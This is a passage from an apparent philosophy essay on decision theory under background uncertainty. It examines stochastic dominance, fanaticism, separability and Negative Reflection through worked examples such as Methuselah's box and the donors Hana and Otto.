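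The same sum explains why the gamble's lead at each level is so small. With a scale of a billion years instead of 10,000, the gamble would raise the chance of reaching the central estimate by only about one in 40 million. The sure thing has no advantage at any level to weigh against this, which is a reply to the doubt that such a tiny advantage can support a strict requirement.

Adding an independent background never removes an existing dominance. Under the dominance-only view, it can therefore make a permissible option impermissible, but never the reverse.

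Together, these limits rule out the most alarming kind of disagreement, in which one agent must take the gamble and another must take the sure thing. Suppose two agents value the total good and face the same options with the same probabilities. If one must take the gamble because it dominates, the gamble has the higher expected value, so the sure thing cannot dominate for the other. At worst, one must gamble and the other may choose either option.

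### Which agents escape

The objection does not apply to an agent who maximises expected value, as long as the expectations exist. The expected total is the expected simple payoff plus the expected background, and the expected background is the same for every option, so its level and spread cannot change the ranking. If the background has no expected value, this rule cannot rank the options, but the agent could instead rank them by the expected difference between them, which remains finite in ordinary choices.

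Agents with a bounded utility function over the total depend on more than Tarsney's agents do. Suppose Methuselah's utility is again arctan(T/100), where T is his total, and that his other years will come to one of two equally likely amounts:

| His other years | Expected utility of the sure 100 years | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2,000 | 1.154 | 0.837 |
| 4,000 or 6,000 | 1.55041 | 1.55047 |

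The spread is the same in both rows, but he plays safe in one and gambles in the other. The level matters because his utility function curves sharply near zero and only gently at 4,000. The level can change his choice only when neither option dominates. With a Laplace background whose scale is well above 1,580 years, he gambles at any level, so wide uncertainty removes this dependence on the level.

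Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which dependence on the level leads to very odd priorities. The historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was as good as its present, but cannot rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate, while another would benefit a few people, and only if the records are false.

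Suppose the total is 1,000,000 if the records are accurate and 0 if they are false, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that they are false. With the arctangent function, a benefit of 1 unit that arrives only if the records are false is worth about ten times as much as a benefit of 1,000 units that arrives only if they are accurate. This is because, if the records are accurate, the total is already so near the function's upper limit that nothing anyone does now makes much difference.

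A different kind of bound can avoid this. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) describes an agent that maximises the expected sum of two bounded utility functions, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away. The distant part cancels from every comparison, whether or not the agent knows its amount. It also gives the agent no large-tailed background, because it is bounded below.

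If utility is bounded separately for each galaxy, it matters where people live, which an impartial agent cannot accept. Suppose a galaxy with N happy lives has a utility of N/(N + 1,000). Two galaxies with 1,000 happy people each have a total utility of 1, while one galaxy with 2,000 and an empty one have a total of only about 0.67. If each galaxy holds a million happy people, no number of additional happy people in one could make up for losing everyone in the other.

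Russell also considers the utility function −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives. Like the exponential functions discussed earlier, it ranks options the same way regardless of how many lives are known to exist elsewhere. The function stays between −1 and 0 if all lives are happy, but it has no lower bound if miserable lives count as negative. The agent would then prefer ten miserable lives for certain to a one-in-a-million risk of 30.

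Russell proves that, under some standard assumptions, any agent for whom a known background never matters must be fanatical about very good outcomes, very bad ones or both. One of these assumptions is that certain simple gambles can always be compared with the status quo. He notes that Tarsney's view avoids this result because it leaves many gambles unranked.

Ignoring tiny probabilities does not help either. Beckstead and Thomas consider a careful version of this idea, which they call tail discounting. Except to break ties, the agent ignores any payoff so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below some threshold, and any payoff so bad that the chance of doing at least that badly is too low.

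Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000, and the agent can save one life for certain or take a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a million. With no background, she ignores the chance of saving a million and saves the one. Now add a Laplace background with a scale of a billion lives. She now ignores only totals more than about 8.5 billion lives from the centre, and saving a million lives will rarely push the total that far. She therefore counts nearly all of the possible gain, values the gamble at about ten lives and takes it. Her choice depends on distant galaxies as much as the choice of any agent who follows Tarsney does.

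### Dominance and full separability cannot both hold

The objection assumes there is a consistent way to ignore everything the options don't affect. Russell shows that no such way exists for agents with unbounded goals unless they give up dominance. He builds on earlier work by Seidenfeld and colleagues and by Goodsell.

Wilkinson gives a simple version of the argument using the St Petersburg game. The game has a 50% chance of saving 2 lives, a 25% chance of saving 4, and so on without end, with the chance halving each time the number of lives doubles. Option H is to play the game if a fair coin lands heads and save nobody if it lands tails. Option T is the reverse. The two options offer the same chances of the same results, so they are equally good.

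Suppose someone in a distant galaxy makes a choice that will have exactly the same result as H, with the same coin and the same game. The table shows the chances of each total.

| Total lives saved | H here and H there | T here and H there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The rows continue in the same way. Choosing H doubles the result if the coin lands heads and saves nobody if it lands tails. Choosing T guarantees that one game takes place. The columns differ only in that half the time the total is 2 with T and 0 with H, so T dominates. Under full separability, the distant galaxy could not make one option better than the other.

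The argument depends on the game having no finite average. If it had one, both combinations would have the same average, and neither could dominate. The argument also requires that a large enough gain in one galaxy can make up for a loss in the other, so it does not apply to the agent with two bounded functions.

Anyone who values the total good without limit and respects dominance must therefore accept some dependence on distant value. Russell concludes that our intuitions about separability, though strong, should not be trusted. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the distant result in this example depends on the same coin as the local one, while what happens in real galaxies has no such connection to anyone's donation.

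Wilkinson responds by limiting separability to backgrounds that are independent of the options. The distant H is not independent of the local one, so the contradiction disappears. His argument for fanaticism requires only the limited principle, which is consistent with dominance as far as he can tell.

Russell had already raised a difficulty for repairs of this kind. He considered a different one, which limits separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and asked what could justify that limit without also justifying full separability. Wilkinson agrees that the limit is unsatisfactory. Anyone's uncertainty about the past covers infinitely many possible amounts of value, so a principle restricted to finite cases would not stop uncertainty about ancient Egypt from affecting real choices.

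To defend his own limit, Wilkinson sorts the possible states of the world by how much value the background contains. Within each group, the agent faces the same two options with a fixed amount added to every payoff. His principle is that if one option is better in every group, it is better overall. He thinks adding a constant makes no relevant difference, because which option is better depends on differences in value, not on the absolute amount.

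A cautious agent with a bounded utility function will reject the claim about constants, since she cares more about an extra year when she has few. The principle also supports inferring "better overall" from "better in every group", but Tarsney's argument for fanaticism needs the reverse inference. That argument starts from the premise that the gamble is better overall because of the background, and concludes that the gamble is better by itself.

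The reverse step works if the two options can always be compared. Then, if the gamble were not better by itself, the sure thing would be at least as good in every group, and so overall, which contradicts dominance. But on the dominance-only view, the options are unranked in each group and the agent may choose either, so Tarsney can accept Wilkinson's principle without accepting fanaticism. The disagreement depends on whether a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options, or may leave some pairs unranked until it takes the background into account.

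### Two donors with different cosmologies

Suppose Hana and Otto both value the total good and rule out only dominated options. Each faces the choice Tarsney describes between saving 100 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the end of civilisation, and they agree about what is at stake.

Hana believes that Earth is the only inhabited planet and that only humans have welfare. Otto believes that there are inhabited planets in other galaxies, and has very little idea how life goes there. Each has a Laplace background:

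| | Hana | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles (lives) | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| How much the sure option raises the chance of reaching the central estimate | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| How much the long shot raises it | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Totals that the sure option is more likely to reach | All up to about 3 billion above the centre | None |

Otto must support the long shot, while Hana may save the hundred people. Nothing either of them does will ever reach another galaxy, and if they make the same choice, the effects are the same.

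Otto is required to take the long shot because he has no reason left to refuse it. Hana can defend the sure option by naming almost any total she would hate to fall short of, since the sure option gives her a better chance of reaching it. Otto can't do this, because there is no total that the sure option gives him a better chance of reaching. This does not mean that the long shot does more good when Otto takes it, or that Hana would be wrong to take it too.

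Two investors may differ in the same way. If both receive the same offer but one has much more uncertain wealth elsewhere, a good adviser may tell only that investor to accept, and nobody thinks this strange. Otto's case seems stranger because few people think of welfare on other planets as they think of their own savings. But Otto does, or at least valuing the total good impartially commits him to doing so.

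Someone who still finds the difference between them unacceptable can remove it in several ways. Wilkinson would have both take the long shot, but then they must also take it when its chance of success is one in 10³⁰. If both measured each option by the difference it makes, they could save the hundred people, but they would have to accept the same drawback as Ben. Both could also stop caring about the other galaxies, though they would then no longer value the total good.

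## The objection from learning about distant value

Otto has to take the long shot only because he is very unsure how life goes in other galaxies. If he learned the exact total value there, he would be free to save the hundred people instead, whatever that total was. He knows this in advance, so it is puzzling that he must take the long shot now.

In Tarsney's story, Methuselah's box opens after he has chosen between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. In the simplest version of the puzzle, he can open it before he chooses.

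### Opening the box early

If the number in the box is 3,000, the sure thing gives Methuselah a total of 3,100 years, and the gamble gives him 4,500 with probability 0.1 and 3,000 otherwise. If the number is −8,000, the sure thing gives him −7,900, and the gamble gives him −6,500 or −8,000 with the same probabilities. Adding a known number to every payoff doesn't change how the options compare, so neither option dominates in either case, just as neither would without the box. On the dominance-only view, he may therefore take the sure 100 years after seeing any number at all, even though he must gamble while the box is shut.

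This conflicts with a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. If one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is not better before the agent knows the answer. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates the principle with a traveller who expects either heavy rain or burning sun. She would rather have an umbrella in the rain and doesn't mind either way in the sun, so it would be odd if she preferred to leave the umbrella at home.

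Russell applies the principle only to questions whose possible answers each have a probability above zero. The question of which exact number is in the box does not qualify, since a Laplace distribution gives every number a probability of zero. A coarser question does qualify, such as whether the number, rounded down to whole thousands, is an even or an odd number of thousands. If Methuselah learns only that the answer is "even", the number may lie between 0 and 1,000 or between −2,000 and −1,000, but not between −1,000 and 0.

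This gap matters because the gamble brings him to a total of at least 100 mainly from starting totals below zero, and there are now fewer of those. The sure thing gives him a 52.5% chance of a total of at least 100 years, and the gamble gives him 52.0%. If the answer is "odd", the sure thing has a similar advantage at a total of 1,100. So once he learns the answer to a single question with two equally likely answers, he no longer has to gamble, whichever answer he gets.

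### The Indology Objection

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) uses this kind of reversal against everyone who rejects fanaticism. The objection is named after the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know even less about than ancient Egypt.

Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that some long shot is no better than some sure benefit, however large the prize. Wilkinson adds Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known outcome elsewhere to both options never changes their ranking. Together, these imply that the long shot is no better whatever happened in the Indus Valley. But if the agent's uncertainty about the valley is wide enough and has large tails, the long shot dominates, so it is better.

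She could now spend years researching the valley, but she knows she will conclude that the long shot is no better, whatever she finds. Wilkinson argues that she should draw that conclusion today, without the research, but dominance rules this out. He finds the resulting conflict more absurd than fanaticism.

She can avoid this problem by rejecting Background Independence, as an agent does if her utility is a bounded function of total value. But then her choice can depend on how well life went in the valley, so she faces a form of the Egyptology objection from the previous section.

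The Indus Valley is a stand-in for any background. It had far too few inhabitants to produce the uncertainty required for dominance to favor a very long shot. Without that uncertainty, an agent who takes the dominance-only view may refuse the long shot both before and after her research. Wilkinson is arguing about consistency, so he needs only a possible background. An actual reversal happens only in choices like Otto's, where the background is wide enough for dominance to hold.

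Kosonen retells the argument with a distant planet that has between 0 and n happy lives. In this version, the long shot succeeds if and only if the planet has none. This makes the arithmetic easier, but it also changes what the agent can learn. If she learns that the planet has no happy lives, she knows that the long shot will succeed and is better than the sure benefit. She can therefore prefer the long shot before she learns the number without violating Negative Reflection.

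The example would still fail if the planet were independent of the long shot, because a long shot cannot dominate a sure benefit when the background cannot fall below zero. The argument requires a background like the number in Methuselah's box, which is independent of his choice and has no lowest value.

### Which agents are exposed

An agent that maximises expected utility does not have this problem as long as the expectations are finite. Let u be its utility function and b the number in the box. Once the agent knows b, the gamble's advantage over the sure thing is

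0.1·u(b + 1500) + 0.9·u(b) − u(b + 100).

While the box is shut, the gamble's advantage is the probability-weighted average of this quantity over all values of b. The gamble dominates while the box is shut, so this average must be above zero for any strictly increasing u. It could not be above zero if the sure thing were at least as good at every b, so the agent must already prefer the gamble at some values of b.

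With the arctangent function used earlier, for example, Methuselah prefers the sure thing only if the number is between about −220 and 2,700, which has about a 13% chance. He expects to gamble in the other 87% of cases, so it makes sense that he also gambles while the box is shut.

Someone who departs from expected utility can be in a different position. Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows an agent to value a gamble at its worst payoff plus each possible improvement weighted by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose Methuselah follows this rule and counts every year equally. If he knows the number is b, the gamble is worth b + 0.01 × 1,500, or b + 15, so he prefers the sure b + 100 whatever b is. With the box shut, the sure thing is worth −7,400 to him and the gamble about −7,355, so he prefers the gamble.

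The table compares these agents with some others from earlier sections.

| Agent | After seeing the number | While the box is shut | Does it violate the principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-only view | May take either, whatever the number | Must gamble | Yes |
| Risk-weighted, as above | Takes the sure thing, whatever the number | Gambles | Yes |
| Exponential utility with c = 500 | Takes the sure thing, whatever the number | Has no finite expected utility, but must gamble if it respects dominance | Yes |
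| Arctangent utility | Takes the sure thing for some numbers and gambles for the rest | Gambles | No |
| Expected value | Gambles, whatever the number | Gambles | No |
| Ben, who cares only about the difference he makes | May take either | May take either | No |

### Choosing whether to look

If opening the box removes the requirement to gamble, an agent might open it for that reason. Suppose Methuselah takes the dominance-only view, dislikes risk, and plans to look in the box and then take the sure 100 years whatever he sees. Looking does not change the number in the box, so this plan gives him the same chance of every total as taking the 100 years without looking. The gamble dominates both, so the plan is impermissible, even though taking the 100 years would be permissible once he had looked.

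He may look in the box and then gamble. But if he expects to play safe after looking, dominance requires him to leave the box shut, even if that means giving up 40 happy years. Giving up those years and then gambling still dominates looking and then playing safe, but giving up more than about 40 years does not.

The objection is harder for the risk-weighted agent to answer because he prefers the sure thing once he has seen the number. He would give up about 45 happy years to keep the box shut, although he could open it without losing anything and ignore the number.

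By contrast, free information never lowers the expected utility of a maximiser with finite expectations, because it can still choose whatever it would have chosen without looking. With the arctangent function, looking raises Methuselah's expected utility from 0.0215 to about 0.030, because he can choose the safe option when the number is near zero.

Nobody can learn the exact welfare of other galaxies, but research may narrow the uncertainty about it, and even partial knowledge can be enough. By the threshold given earlier for a Laplace background, Otto could save the hundred people once research had narrowed his dispersion by a factor of about 7,000, to roughly 140 billion lives.

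If he did the research only to save them, he would be in the same position as Methuselah with his plan to look and play safe, but if he did it out of curiosity and it happened to narrow his uncertainty that much, he would be permitted to save them. It is uncomfortable that the permission depends on whether he expected the result, but the difference comes from what he knew when he made each choice.

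### Replies and their costs

The reply that best fits Tarsney's view is to reject Negative Reflection, which is much less plausible when an agent cannot rank its options. Suppose someone cannot decide between a week in Rome and a week in the mountains, and an extra 10 dollars with either one would not settle it. A coin toss decides which trip goes in which of two envelopes, and the second envelope also contains 10 dollars. Each envelope is equally likely to contain each trip, so the second dominates the first. Yet if she learned which trip was in which envelope, she could not rank them, since she would be comparing, say, Rome with the mountains plus 10 dollars.

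Most people would take the second envelope anyway. Methuselah's choice is similar in that neither option is better once he knows the number. But he can rank any two totals, whereas she cannot rank the trips themselves. He only lacks a ranking between a sure total and a gamble, and someone with a settled attitude to risk usually has one.

If Methuselah has no settled attitude, rejecting the principle means that he may take the sure thing at each number but may not plan to take it at every number. He could avoid dominated plans by choosing a utility function with finite expectations and sticking to it. That would bring back much of the expected-utility theory that the dominance-only view was meant to replace, although he could still choose how cautious to be.

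Another possible defense of the reversal is that a lack of information often creates requirements. A doctor may know that a patient has one of two diseases, but not which. One drug cures the first disease but is fatal in the second, another does the reverse, and a third relieves both without curing either. Nobody finds it strange that she must give the third drug while she doesn't know the disease, but must not give it once she knows, whichever disease it is.

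The doctor does not violate Negative Reflection, though, because the principle applies to two options at a time. The third drug is better than the first if the patient has the second disease, and better than the second if the patient has the first, so in each comparison the doctor could learn something that favours the third drug. Methuselah has only two options, and on the dominance-only view no number makes the gamble better. Anyone who relies on this defence must accept that ignorance can make an option required even when nothing the agent could learn would support choosing it.

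Wilkinson proposes that Methuselah rank options by expected value whether the box is open or shut. This removes the reversal, since the gamble is then better at every number, but it commits him to fanaticism. It also does not fully preserve the principle, because Russell proves that Negative Reflection and dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

Kosonen explains why with the St Petersburg game from the previous section. Suppose the game pays in dollars, and an improved game, played with separate coins, pays 1 dollar more in each case. The improved game dominates the original, so it is better now. But a fanatical agent would rather play the original than have any finite sum, so once she learns what the improved game paid, she will prefer the original, whatever the amount. This puts her in Methuselah's position.

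The agent can also lose money this way. Suppose she holds a ticket for the improved game and knows that, after it pays out, she will be offered a ticket to the original game in exchange for her winnings and another 100 dollars. She also knows that she will accept. She would therefore pay 50 dollars now to make the swap impossible, even though she could refuse it later for free.

These cases all require a game with no finite expected value. When expected values are finite, an option's expected value now is the average of the expected values it would have after each possible answer, so an agent who maximises expected value cannot violate the principle. Methuselah's case, where every expected value is finite, is therefore worse for the dominance-only view than the St Petersburg games are for expected value, unless infinite games are a fair test of a general theory. Kosonen leaves open whether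 they are. Russell shows that restricted versions of the reflection principle can still support fanaticism, and he calls all the remaining consistent views "very strange".

The last reply is that Methuselah never had to gamble, even with the box shut. This is correct for an agent like Ben, whose goal includes no background, so the number in the box is irrelevant to it. An agent who does care about the total can accept the reply only by rejecting the rule against dominated options.

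Russell divides that rule into two parts. Options that give the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good, and an option that is certain to turn out better than another is better. Methuselah could imagine a second box with the same distribution as the first, whose numbers are matched to the first box's so that the gamble with the second box always turns out at least as well as the sure thing with the first, and sometimes better. To refuse the gamble, he would have to say either that it matters which of two identically distributed boxes his number comes from, or that being certain to do at least as well and possibly better is no advantage. Russell finds the first claim untenable for coin tosses, and thinks that if the second were true, it would be unclear what it means to call one option better than another.
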